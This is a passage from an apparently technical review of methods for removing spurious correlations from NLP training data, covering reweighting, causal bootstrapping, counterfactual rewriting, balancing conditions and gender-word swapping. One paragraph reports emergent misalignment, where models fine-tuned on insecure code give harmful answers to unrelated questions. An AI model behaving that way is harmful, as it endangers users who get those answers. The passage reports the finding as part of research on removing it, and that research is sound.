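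Replacing the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, 0.5–4.7% of the total, lowered accuracy on those facts, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either one, 17–44% of the total, completely suppressed learning of those facts. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case. Co-occurrence therefore causes learning, as the 2022 estimates implied, but recent co-occurrences are only part of the cause. The experiments cover only 150 to 500 steps near the start of pre-training, so they are weaker evidence about a finished model.

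Their experiment on gender comes closest to debiasing a dataset. In documents that mentioned a stereotyped profession, they changed every pronoun that fitted the stereotype to the opposite gender. Both models were then less likely to resolve ambiguous-looking pronouns according to stereotype, for both mostly male and mostly female professions. Swapping pronouns leaves most of the text unchanged, whereas Nadkarni and colleagues warn that removing whole documents also changes word frequencies and the mix of topics. Kandpal and colleagues had earlier deleted 30% of a pre-training set to remove certain co-occurrences, so some of the effect they found may have come from those other changes.

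Experiments from 2026 hold more of the data fixed. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) trained small models on synthetic "eras" with the same numbers of words, names and answers, varying only how each answer's supporting evidence was spread over the eras. Making the evidence depend on the era raised its measure of era dependence from 0.229 to 0.351, while a constant half-and-half mixture of conflicting evidence did not raise it. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reloaded the same snapshot five times and continued training on 4,000 sentences, changing only the relative frequency with which people and keywords appeared together. The models' preferences moved in the expected direction in all nine combinations of model and random seed, but the average slope was about ten times as steep for Ministral (0.531) as for Llama (0.054).

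Opposite changes to a dataset can have effects of different sizes. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports fine-tuning GPT-2 on verbs that usually appear in one of two constructions, as "explain" appears in "explain it to me" rather than "explain me it". Tripling the frequency of the usual construction strengthened the model's preference for it by 0.73, but tripling the frequency of the unusual one weakened that preference by only 0.29. Correcting a skewed dataset therefore may not fully undo the skew's effect on the model.

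### Debiasing as a stochastic intervention

Researchers who debias a dataset want some reviews to contain a negation and others not, with the negation independent of the label. This requires a stochastic intervention, which gives B, the presence of a negation, a new distribution instead of one fixed value. The intervention do(B=1) would not work because it would put a negation in every review.

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, work this out for anti-causal tasks. Write X* for the B-free part of the text. The distribution of the training data is then a product of four factors:

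P(Y) · P(B | Y) · P(X* | Y) · P(X | X*, B)

The label has some frequency, it is associated with B to some degree, it influences the B-free part, and the full text follows from the B-free part and B. The intervention replaces P(B | Y) with P(B) and leaves the other three factors alone. It is as if someone tossed a coin for each reviewer, without looking at the reviewer's opinion, to decide whether the review must contain a negation. The result is the unconfounded distribution, P⊥:

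P⊥ = P(Y) · P(B) · P(X* | Y) · P(X | X*, B)

P⊥ is also the average of the distributions under do(B=0) and do(B=1), weighted by the coin's probabilities. The coin need not be fair; Feder, Wald and colleagues make all values of B equally likely only for simplicity. The name "unconfounded" remains in use even when the link between B and Y did not come from a confounder, as with the negations in crowd-written contradictions.

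### Why the unconfounded distribution is worth training on

No real site has data distributed like P⊥, so training a model on it needs a justification. Feder, Wald and colleagues give a worst-case argument, which they credit to *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021). It covers the family of distributions that match the training data in all four factors except P(B | Y), which can be anything. Some of these distributions have the same correlation as the training data, and some have it reversed. The best possible classifier under P⊥, h*, has the lowest worst-case error over this family. The proof has three steps.

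1. The error of a classifier that uses only X* depends only on the joint distribution of X* and Y. Every member of the family has the same P(Y) and P(X* | Y), so such a classifier has the same error everywhere.
2. Under P⊥, B says nothing about the label. Whatever the text contains beyond X* comes from B, so it says nothing more about the label either. The best classifier under P⊥ therefore uses only X*, and by step 1 its error is the same across the family.
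3. Any other classifier does at least as badly as h* under P⊥. Since P⊥ belongs to the family, the other classifier's worst case is at least as bad as the constant error of h*.

The guarantee can mean lower accuracy on data that resembles the training set. In an invented example, half of the reviews are positive, the B-free part points to the right label in 80% of them, and B agrees with the label in 90% of the training reviews. When the two conflict, B is more likely to be right, so the most accurate classifier for data like the training set uses only B. It scores 90% there and 10% on a site where the correlation is reversed. The classifier h* scores 80% on both, so someone who knows that the new data will resemble the old has no reason to choose it.

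The guarantee covers changes in the link between B and Y, but not a lower disease rate at another hospital or a change in how reviewers express their opinions. The proof also assumes that X* can be recovered exactly from the text, which is doubtful for a feature such as dialect. The feature also has to be known in advance. The argument extends beyond anti-causal tasks. Feder, Wald and colleagues cite a theorem by Wang and Veitch under which adding counterfactual texts yields the best invariant predictor whenever the link between B and Y is purely spurious.

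### Zero information gain

Sun and colleagues reach almost the same goal from information theory. The information gain is the reduction in uncertainty about the label, in bits, from knowing B. With H for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty,

IG(Y,B) = H(Y) − H(Y | B) = Σ_b P(b) Σ_y P(y | b) · log₂ [P(y | b) / P(y)]

They want a training set in which IG(Y,B) is zero, and point out that it will be if P(y | b) = P(y) for all values of y and b. The converse also holds, because for each b the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(Y | B=b) and P(Y), which is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Y and B are then independent, so P(B | Y) = P(B) as well, as under the stochastic intervention.

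They then add a further condition. Since nothing is known beforehand about the label, they argue, P(Y) should be uniform, so that the data does not favour any answer. Every label must then be equally common for each value of B. In terms of counts,

N(y_i, b) = N(y_j, b) for any two labels y_i and y_j and every value b

Zero information gain does not require equal label counts. If 10% of records with a header and 10% of records without one come from patients with a disease, the header carries no information about the disease, but the label counts are far from equal. An intervention on B also cannot make the labels uniform, because B does not affect Y in these graphs. Making them uniform would require adding, dropping or reweighting patients, and a model trained on the result might diagnose the disease too often. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by sampling equal numbers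 of each label wherever the task has a fixed set of labels. *Mechanism Learning* (2024), which resamples data to simulate an intervention on the label, treats the label distribution as a free choice. Keeping the observed distribution avoids a shift between the original and resampled data, while a uniform one may suit data with very unequal classes.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) require P(y | word) to be uniform over the labels for every word in an unbiased dataset. Sun and colleagues later set nearly the same condition for instruction-tuning datasets, and say they are the first to set strict criteria for an unbiased one. Their condition applies to any feature they have identified as biased, which may be more abstract than a word, such as how famous the person in an answer is.

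The two papers disagree about how exact the balance has to be. Sun and colleagues accept approximate equality, arguing that large language models are unlikely to learn slight correlations. Gardner and colleagues looked at the SNLI words with the strongest statistical evidence of a link to a label, many of them very common words with only a slight skew, such as "for" and "to". When they gave a model trained on SNLI only one of these words as input, it assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher than it did for words with the weakest evidence. One-word inputs are unnatural and the model was small, so the result may not hold for current models, but it is a reason to measure the effect of a small imbalance before ignoring it.

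### A worked example

Suppose that a collection of 1,000 film reviews has these counts.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a negation | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Without a negation | 400 | 200 | 600 |

The labels are balanced, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Among the reviews with a negation, a quarter are positive, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. Among the others, two thirds are positive, which leaves 0.918 bits. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.811 + 0.6 × 0.918 ≈ 0.875, so the information gain is about 0.125 bits. A classifier that used only the presence of a negation would still get 70% of the reviews right.

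Gardner and colleagues model such a skew with a data collector who draws from a balanced source but, with probability r, rejects each example that pairs the word with the unexpected label. The expected label then makes up 1/(2 − r) of the examples with the word. Here that share is 0.75, so r = 2/3, as if there had been 300 positive reviews with a negation and the collector had thrown out 200. Collecting more reviews in the same way would make the estimate of the share more precise but leave the share itself at 0.75.

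Reweighting corrects the skew without touching the texts. Each review gets the weight

w = P(y) · P(b) / P(y, b)

Positive reviews with a negation get a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 2, so an error on one of them counts double during training.

Rewriting moves reviews between the rows of the table by adding or removing a negation. The labels stay the same, so each class still has 500 reviews, and independence requires equal numbers of negations in the two classes. The gap is 200, and each rewrite can close it by at most one, so at least 200 reviews must change. Sun and colleagues treat the search for the smallest number of changes as a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Here it has many solutions, because the 200 reviews can come from either class or a mix of both.

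| | Positive, negation | Negative, negation | Positive, no negation | Negative, no negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 100 | 300 | 400 | 200 |
| Weight per review | 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Total after reweighting | 200 | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Add negation to 200 positive reviews | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Remove it from 200 negative reviews | 100 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Rewrite 100 reviews of each class | 200 | 200 | 300 | 300 |
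| Keep each review and add its opposite version | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

All of these have zero information gain, but they are different interventions. The share of reviews with a negation rises from 40% to 60% if all 200 rewritten reviews are positive, falls to 20% if all are negative, and stays at 40% if half are. If all 200 are positive, any stylistic trace of the rewriting also becomes a new clue to the label. The reviews to be rewritten should be chosen at random from their class, because picking the easiest ones to rewrite, such as the shortest, will associate negation with length.

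The last row shows the approach of Feder, Wald and colleagues, who train on every text under every value of B. This takes 1,000 rewrites instead of 200, but nobody has to choose which reviews to change, and the B-free part of every review appears once with a negation and once without.

### Reweighting, resampling and rewriting

Resampling is closely related to reweighting, but it draws an example twice as often instead of counting it double. *Causal bootstrapping* (Little and Badawy, 2019) presents a general version. The method uses a causal graph to derive a formula for the interventional distribution, turns the formula into a sampling probability for each example, and draws a new dataset from the old one. If the distribution is not identifiable, no such probabilities exist.

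In *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps*, Gowda, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied the method to deep neural networks and worked out the probabilities for several more graphs. They intervene on the label instead of on B, which cuts the arrow from the confounder into Y. If B is the confounder and is recorded, as with the hospital an X-ray comes from, they draw an example of class y with probability proportional to 1/P(y | b). For the positive reviews above, this gives 4 with a negation and 1.5 without, the same ratio as the weights 2 and 0.75. In this simple case, causal bootstrapping and ordinary reweighting produce the same distribution.

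They differ when the confounder is unknown. Causal bootstrapping can then use a recorded mediator Z, provided that the label affects the input only through Z and the confounder affects Z only through the label. Gowda and colleagues give the example of a biomarker that lies between a disease and its signs on an X-ray. To get examples of class y, the method draws from all patients, choosing patient n with a probability proportional to P(z_n | y) / P(z_n | y_n), and relabels those it chooses as y. A sick patient whose biomarker looks healthy can therefore be used as an example of a healthy patient, because the disease affects the X-ray only through the biomarker.

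Gowda and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays from two sources, with the source matching the label in 95% of the training images. Models trained the ordinary way lost more than 40% of their performance when the correlation was removed or reversed. When the confounder was recorded, causal bootstrapping and simple upsampling (repeating examples from the rare combinations) both prevented most of the loss. Only causal bootstrapping could be used when the confounder was hidden, and it worked about as well as before. But the researchers generated the mediator artificially to fit the required graph, and few text datasets record anything comparable.

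Even with B recorded, weights based only on Y and B do not always reproduce the unconfounded distribution, because they change how much each group of reviews counts but not the content of the reviews in it. This is harmless in an anti-causal task, where B and the B-free part are already independent among reviews with the same label. In the helpfulness task with a common cause, the two are still related within a label, and the positive reviews among those voted helpful have less substance on average. That difference remains after the reweighting, although it would disappear if each review were made positive or negative by coin flip. Removing it requires weights based on the type of product, or a positive and a negative version of every review.

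Reweighting and resampling also need positivity. If the collection had no positive reviews with a negation, the weight for that group would be 0.2 divided by zero, and resampling would have no reviews to draw from it. The restaurant reviews filtered by mention of the ambiance have this gap. Rewriting can fill it by creating texts that the dataset lacks, but what those texts look like then depends on the rewriter's knowledge rather than on the data.

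### How many examples each method needs

With unlimited data and a suitable graph, reweighting and perfect rewriting lead to the same classifier. They differ in how much data they need. Feder, Wald and colleagues compare them using results from Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of a classifier under P⊥ exceeds its weighted error on N training examples by no more than

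√(2 · d₂ · log(1/δ) / N) + d∞ · log(1/δ) / N

Here d₂ is the average squared weight, which is 1.21 in the example above, and d∞ is the largest weight. Since d₂ divides N in the main term, 1,000 reweighted reviews are about as informative as 830 reviews from the unconfounded distribution. (Feder, Wald and colleagues print the formula for d₂ with the ratio of probabilities upside down, which would give 1.17 instead.)

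The loss grows quickly with the correlation. If only 10 positive reviews and 390 negative ones had a negation, with the same class sizes and total number of negations, each of those 10 positive reviews would have a weight of 20. The average squared weight would be 5.1, and the 1,000 reviews would be worth fewer than 200 equally weighted ones. Any incidental content in those 10 reviews would have a large influence on the model.

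For rewriting, the corresponding bound contains neither d₂ nor d∞. With perfect counterfactuals, the excess is at most

√(log(1/δ) / N)

N is still the number of original reviews, because a second version of a review is not an independent observation. If the rewrites are imperfect, the bound has an additional term for the distance between the rewritten texts and the true counterfactual texts, averaged over the values of B. This distance does not shrink as N grows. The version that Feder, Wald and colleagues prove has a further term that more data does not remove, which is the error of the best classifier on the rewritten data plus its error under P⊥.

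The choice is therefore between two kinds of error. Reweighting uses only real texts but becomes unreliable when some combinations are rare, a problem that more data fixes. Rewriting remains reliable when combinations are rare, but it introduces the rewriter's mistakes, which persist however much data is added. The bounds do not show when one method becomes more accurate than the other, because they are upper limits and the true errors may be much lower.

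In a simulation, Feder, Wald and colleagues generated numerical data in which B had eight values and the true counterfactuals were known. They then corrupted the counterfactuals by moving B's part of the data only some of the way to its new value. Even when it moved about a fifth of the way on average and the correlation was strong, training on the corrupted counterfactuals worked better than reweighting. This error is mild, though, because the part of the data that B doesn't affect always stayed intact, whereas a language model that rewrites a review can also change the opinion in it.

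## Does balancing a biased feature remove its influence?

Balancing makes B independent of the label in the training data, in the hope that a model trained on that data will ignore B. For anti-causal tasks, the worst-case argument of Feder, Wald and colleagues supports this, but only for the best possible classifier under the unconfounded distribution. Balanced data does not always follow that distribution, and a trained model is not always the best classifier.

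### Four causal graphs

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, balanced data from four causal graphs and checked what the models learned. They define joint balancing as multiplying the probability of each example by P(y) · P(b) / P(y, b), the same weight that corrected the film reviews. They mostly did this by subsampling, discarding examples with common combinations of B and Y until the two were independent.

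Making the classes equally large is not enough to stop a biased feature B from predicting the label Y. In one of their examples, a quarter of the cases have Y=1. All of those cases have B=1, as do a third of the rest, so half of all cases have B=1. Equalising the classes raises that share to two thirds, and B still predicts the label.

Their simplest graph is anti-causal, with a hidden common cause of B and Y. A network had to predict Y, whether a handwritten digit was below 5, and B was the colour, red or blue, of a band of noise at the top of the image. In the biased training set, the noise was red in 95% of the images with one label and 10% of those with the other. In the unbiased test set, colour and label were unrelated.

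| Task | Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on unbiased data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Biased | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits | Balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Digits with a second hidden factor | Balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits with entangled features | Balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Review helpfulness | Only classes balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
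| Review helpfulness | Balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |

The last column gives the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. The paper's appendix defines the groups by B alone, but two groups of equal size cannot average 67.2% if one is at 0%. The figures must refer to smaller groups, presumably the four combinations of label and B.

In the simple digit task, balancing worked as intended. A linear classifier identified the colour from the biased network's internal representation 99.6% of the time, but only 48.6% of the time from the balanced network's, which is no better than guessing.

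The second hidden factor was the position of a green cross, which also correlated with the label. The cross appeared in one of its two positions in 20% of images with one label and 90% of images with the other. Schrouff and colleagues balanced the colour but not the cross, and the network used the cross. A text dataset has the same problem if someone balances negation but review length also predicts the label.

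In the entangled task, the noise had one colour if B and the label Y were both 0, and a second colour otherwise. B and Y were independent in the training data, but the first colour still appeared only with label 0, and images with the second colour were twice as likely to have label 1 as label 0. In the test images, colour was no longer linked to the label. A network that had learned to predict the label from the colour would therefore misclassify every test image with the first colour and label 1, which would explain the 0% accuracy in the worst group.

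In the helpfulness task, which is causal, BERT had to predict whether readers found a clothing review helpful. B was a meaningless suffix on common words, tied to the label by an artificial common cause. Balancing raised accuracy in the worst group from 9.2% to 39.9%. Among reviews with the same label, it also reduced the gap in predictions between the two suffixes from 0.542 to 0.060. Schrouff and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy from 65.8% to 57.4% as a major drawback, but this comparison exaggerates the loss because the 65.8% comes from data in which the suffix helps to predict the label. On unbiased data, the balanced model was slightly better.

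### Why balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing does not in general erase the link between B and Y from the causal graph and leave everything else unchanged. The helpfulness task shows why. Suppose that 400 reviews are either substantial or thin, and either positive or negative. Substance makes a review more helpful. Positive reviews also get more helpful votes, but only because product type affects both sentiment and votes. The counts are invented.

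| Review | Helpful | Not helpful | Total | Total after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial, positive | 90 | 10 | 100 | 80 |
| Thin, positive | 60 | 40 | 100 | 120 |
| Substantial, negative | 40 | 60 | 100 | 120 |
| Thin, negative | 10 | 90 | 100 | 80 |

The data contain 150 helpful and 50 unhelpful positive reviews, and 50 helpful and 150 unhelpful negative ones. Joint balancing gives a weight of 2/3 to each review in the two common combinations and 2 to each review in the two rare ones. After weighting, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews are helpful, so B alone does not predict the label.

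But balancing has created a new correlation. Half of the positive reviews were substantial before, as were half of the negative ones. Now the shares are 40% and 60%. With X* for the B-free part of the text, here the substance, and Q for the balanced distribution, the general formula is

Q(x* | b) = Σ_y P(x* | y, b) · P(y)

The label is a collider between substance and the common cause, so P(x* | y, b) depends on b. In the original data, the weights in this sum are P(y | b), which cancel that dependence, so the result is the same for every b. Balancing replaces the weights with P(y), which don't cancel it, so the result varies with b.

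B also remains useful to a classifier that has substance as an input. In the balanced data, 75% of substantial positive reviews are helpful, compared with 67% of substantial negative ones. For thin reviews, the figures are 33% and 25%. Tossing a coin to decide whether each review was positive would have actually cut the link, and then 65% of substantial reviews and 35% of thin ones would have been helpful, whatever the value of B. The best classifier for the balanced data therefore still uses B, but much less than the best classifier for the original data, where 90% of substantial positive reviews and 40% of substantial negative ones are helpful.

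Schrouff and colleagues give two conditions under which this cannot happen. Let R be everything in the input other than X*. In the original data,

1. R must be independent of Y and X* once B is known, and
2. X* must be independent of B once Y is known.

Under these conditions, the probability of a label in the balanced data is

Q(y | r, x*) ∝ P(y) · P(x* | y) · Σ_b P(r | b) · P(b)

The sum is the same for every label, so it cancels and leaves P(y | x*). The best classifier then uses only X*, and its error stays the same however the link between B and Y changes. The simple digit task meets both conditions. The green cross and the entangled colour break condition 1, because each still depends on the label when B is fixed. The helpfulness task breaks condition 2. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may still work for a task that breaks one of them.

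### Adding a penalty to balanced data

If a training penalty is added because balancing fell short, the two can interfere with each other. Under Veitch and colleagues' theorem, predictions for a causal task with a common cause should be independent of B overall. A penalty that enforces this suits the original 400 reviews, where positive and negative reviews are equally substantial. In the balanced version they are not, so the same penalty discourages the model from using substance.

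Schrouff and colleagues saw this with BERT on the Amazon reviews. On the original data, a medium or strong penalty made accuracy nearly constant, regardless of how the suffix and the label were linked in the test set. On balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy less stable. At similar penalty strengths, the models trained on balanced data were also less accurate on every test set. These results are better evidence than the drop from 65.8% to 57.4% that balancing harms models in causal tasks.

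In anti-causal tasks, the theorem requires independence within each label, which balancing preserves. Adding the corresponding penalty when training on balanced data made little difference in the simple digit task and greatly improved worst-group performance in the entangled one. With the green cross, however, it reduced worst-group performance to chance. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the network came to rely only on the cross.

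They also tried to infer the graph from such results, using photographs of celebrities. The task was to detect blond hair, which half of the women in the collection have, compared with about 7% of the men. On a test set balanced for gender and hair colour, balancing the training data raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, and pre-training the network on another image collection raised it further, to 72.6%. On the original data, a within-label penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to 14.6%. This pattern resembles the green-cross case, so they conclude that there is another common cause. The diagnosis is tentative because they found no recorded attribute that still correlated strongly with hair colour after balancing.

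### Models that prefer the easy feature

The conditions describe the best classifier for a dataset, but training may produce a different one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to determine the label. The networks used only the digit. On artificial data, networks also relied only on the simplest feature even when the complex ones were more predictive, which lowered their accuracy, including on data like the training set.

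A network can rely on a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts the label better. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied how easy a feature is to extract ("availability") separately from how well it predicts the label ("predictivity"). One feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the other, a shortcut, agreed less often but had a larger numerical scale. When the difference in scale was large enough, the networks relied more on the shortcut. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and it grew with depth. An image network behaved similarly when the shortcut was the colour of a larger object.

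Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found that even a linear model preferred a shortcut. Of the model's 300 inputs, one was the label itself, one was a shortcut that agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and was ten times as large, and the other 298 were noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, but it classified fewer than 40% of new examples correctly when the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Using only the input that was the label would have given 100% accuracy on both sets.

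This happens because, once a linear model can separate the classes, standard training moves it towards the max-margin solution, which uses the smallest weights that still put every example at least a fixed distance on the right side of the boundary. Because the shortcut input is large, a small weight on it is enough for 90% of the examples. The model can use the noise to memorise the rest one by one. Puli and colleagues prove that this combination needs smaller weights than any solution that depends more on the reliable input, if the exceptions are rare enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is large enough.

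The max-margin solution depends on which examples the model has to separate, not on how much each error counts. As Puli and colleagues point out, reweighting a dataset therefore doesn't change the solution. Subsampling can lead to a better solution, but it leaves fewer examples, which makes overfitting more likely. Reweighting and perfect rewriting are equivalent with unlimited data, but that equivalence is little guide to how a large model behaves when it fits its training set perfectly. Adding rewritten texts should help such a model more than reweighting does, because it adds new examples to separate.

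The shortcuts in these experiments all predicted the label, so the results don't show that a model will rely on a feature unrelated to the label. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) varied how strongly a spurious feature correlated with the label in a digit task. They found that a max-margin classifier's accuracy on data with the correlation reversed worsened gradually as the training correlation grew. They trace the failures to two kinds of skew that the correlation causes in the data, and prove that linear classifiers ignore the spurious feature in simple tasks without those skews. A preference for easy features is therefore a reason to worry about any correlation that remains after approximate balancing, and about easy features that nobody has balanced.

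Equal treatment of groups is harder to achieve than independence from B. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model's tendency to learn simple solutions can harm some groups even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, because those groups are more complex for the model.

### Words, pairs of words and whole texts

So far B has been one known feature, but Gardner and colleagues want no single word to be informative about the label. Their example is "amazing", whose link with positive reviews they attribute mainly to how often reviewers use the word in positive contexts. They call a task a competency problem if no feature alone gives any information about the label and only combinations of features do. They accept that a system built only to sort reviews can make good use of "amazing", and intend the requirement for datasets meant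 to teach or test an understanding of language.

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing single words does too little and balancing everything does too much. They illustrate the first problem with four training texts. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still get all four texts right by memorising word pairs. It will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it will have to guess the label when "good" appears alone.

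If single words are spurious because context can change their meaning, pairs of words are too, so they also need balancing. Schwartz and Stanovsky make the second half of the argument with the XOR function, which equals 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| First input | Second input | XOR label | Label in the added row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
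| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the original four rows, each value of each input appears twice, once with each label. The pair of inputs therefore determines the label, although neither input is informative alone. Balancing the pairs requires adding a copy of each row with the opposite label. Every pair then appears equally often with both labels, and no model can learn to predict the label from the data. The same happens in a text dataset once the balanced combinations are as long as the longest document. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all spurious correlations and still leaves something to learn.

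The added rows are also mislabelled, since the XOR of 0 and 0 is not 1. Someone who rewrote texts and labelled them correctly would never produce such rows. The table therefore shows that a correctly labelled dataset cannot be balanced for the combinations of features that determine the label, but this is not an objection to balancing a feature that doesn't determine the label.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some correlations are worth keeping. People leave most of what they mean unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions. In 2022, for example, "the president of the U.S." meant Joe Biden unless the context indicated another year, such as 2019, or a television series. Readers also assume that people are usually happy to receive a gift and that elephants are usually taller than zebras. A model trained on data that balanced out all such regularities would not learn them.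 Schwartz and Stanovsky agree, however, that models should not use social stereotypes as defaults.

Defaults can also mislead. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews a sentence whose author was surprised that a film differed from their expectations, but didn't say whether the surprise was pleasant. The model called the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of words like "great". They would prefer a model that can decline to answer or ask for more context.

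Researchers have much less to dispute if only named features need balancing. Eisenstein recommends focusing on features like "pizza", which predict the label without affecting it. In a film review, such features include the actors' names but not the word "amazing". Even then, Joshi and colleagues note that balancing one feature may unbalance another.

Naming the feature helps less if the label partly depends on it. After balancing, Joshi and colleagues' model still treated NLI pairs with high word overlap differently from pairs with low overlap, perhaps because the two groups require different knowledge. High-overlap pairs often require only vocabulary, such as knowing that "whole week" means the same as "entire week", while low-overlap pairs may require knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold. Balancing can still help with such features by giving rare constructions,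 such as double negation, more weight in training.

Models also represent irrelevant features differently from features that affect the label. Joshi and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could extract each feature from RoBERTa's representations, where higher scores mean easier extraction. Subsampling lowered the score for an irrelevant "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2, but hardly changed the score for word overlap, which went from 3.5 to 3.6. A model needs to represent overlap to understand the sentences, so finding it in the representations does not show that the model uses it as a shortcut.

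### Fine-tuning large models

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a method that finds the two-word phrases most strongly tied to a label and has a language model rewrite the premises of examples whose hypotheses contain them, so that the label changes but the phrase stays. Each phrase then appears about equally often with two labels. In a task with three labels, the phrase can still help predict the label after this balancing. If it occurs equally often with two labels and never with the third, it rules out the third, which provides 0.58 bits of information about the label when all three are equally common.

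In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) target correlations learned in pre-training, which a balanced fine-tuning set may leave in place. They split each prediction into two steps, "event estimation" and "event intervention", which are meant to be unbiased. Models with about 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned this way on only 100 examples, outperformed both ordinarily fine-tuned models and larger models on two reasoning benchmarks, including on data unlike the training set. The results support the procedure as a whole but do not show what balancing alone would have achieved.

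A biased feature can't be balanced if every training example has it, because positivity fails. This may apply to emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned on insecure code start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains it as shortcut learning, where the model picks up a hidden factor that correlates with the coding task in the fine-tuning data. If every example has that factor, no weighting or subsampling can separate it from the task. The paper's method intervenes on the fine-tuning process instead. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, it removed all of the misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task.

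## What happened when people and simple rules edited the texts?

Before language models could rewrite texts well, researchers edited training data with word lists or paid people to edit it. They call the result counterfactually augmented data, a training set that contains the original examples and edited versions of them. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2021.

The name covers two different edits. One changes the biased feature B and keeps the label Y, and the other changes the label and keeps as much of the remaining text as possible. Suppose a collection has 100 reviews of horror films, 30 of them positive, and 100 reviews of romantic comedies, 70 of them positive, so B is the genre and Y is the opinion. An editor could rewrite each review to be about a film of the other genre while keeping the opinion, or reverse the opinion while keeping the genre. Adding either set of rewritten reviews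 to the originals gives 100 positive and 100 negative reviews of each genre, so genre no longer predicts the label.

Changing the label balances every feature the editors leave untouched, such as the director's name, whereas changing B balances only a feature that someone has named. But the untouched features can include some that do bear on the label but that the editors happened not to use.

### Swapping gendered words

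In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed an edit of B for gender bias. One of their tasks was to decide which words in a text refer to the same person, such as "doctor" and "he" in "The doctor ran because he is late". They copied each training text, replaced gendered words in the copy with their partners from a list (he/she, actor/actress, king/queen), kept the correct answer and trained on both versions. They didn't replace words that referred to a named person, because this would produce nonsensical phrases such as "King Elizabeth".

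The measure of bias was how differently a system scored "he" and "she" as referring to the same occupation. The swaps reduced this difference by 66% and 68% in two systems and changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. However, the test sentences were made with the same kind of swap, so the test covers only the bias that the swaps were designed to change.

The exception for named people leaves part of the bias in place. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) give the example of a text about Tom that continues "He is a successful and powerful executive". The copy keeps "he", so the training set links "he" with "executive" twice. They therefore swapped first names too, pairing the 2,500 most common male and female names in US records so that each name matched one that was about as common and as specific to one gender. They also swapped a random half of the documents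 instead of duplicating all of them, which is closer to the coin toss of a stochastic intervention.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested the swaps on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a word by the contexts it appears in. Before any swaps, words with a strong gender association formed separate male and female clusters. Swapping names as well as other gendered words made the clusters 58% less pure on a collection of news articles and 39% less pure on Wikipedia. But a classifier trained on the Wikipedia embeddings still correctly predicted which gender a word had originally leaned towards 88.9% of the time. Words such as "football" and "business" may remain linked because both appeared near male words before the swaps, and no list of gendered pairs includes them. The researchers add that some of these links are legitimate, such as the one between "engineer" and "car".

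Swaps can also produce texts that nobody would write. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, gives the example of "she gave birth" becoming "he gave birth". A true counterfactual about a man would differ in more than the pronoun.

### Languages with grammatical gender

In many languages, changing one word's gender requires changing others. The Spanish for "the skilled engineer" is "el ingeniero experto" for a man and "la ingeniera experta" for a woman, so replacing only the noun produces an ungrammatical phrase. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, developed a repair with four steps:

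1. Analyse the sentence's grammar.
2. Change the gender of one noun that refers to a person.
3. Use a statistical model to infer which other words must now change to agree with it.
4. Generate the new form of each of those words.

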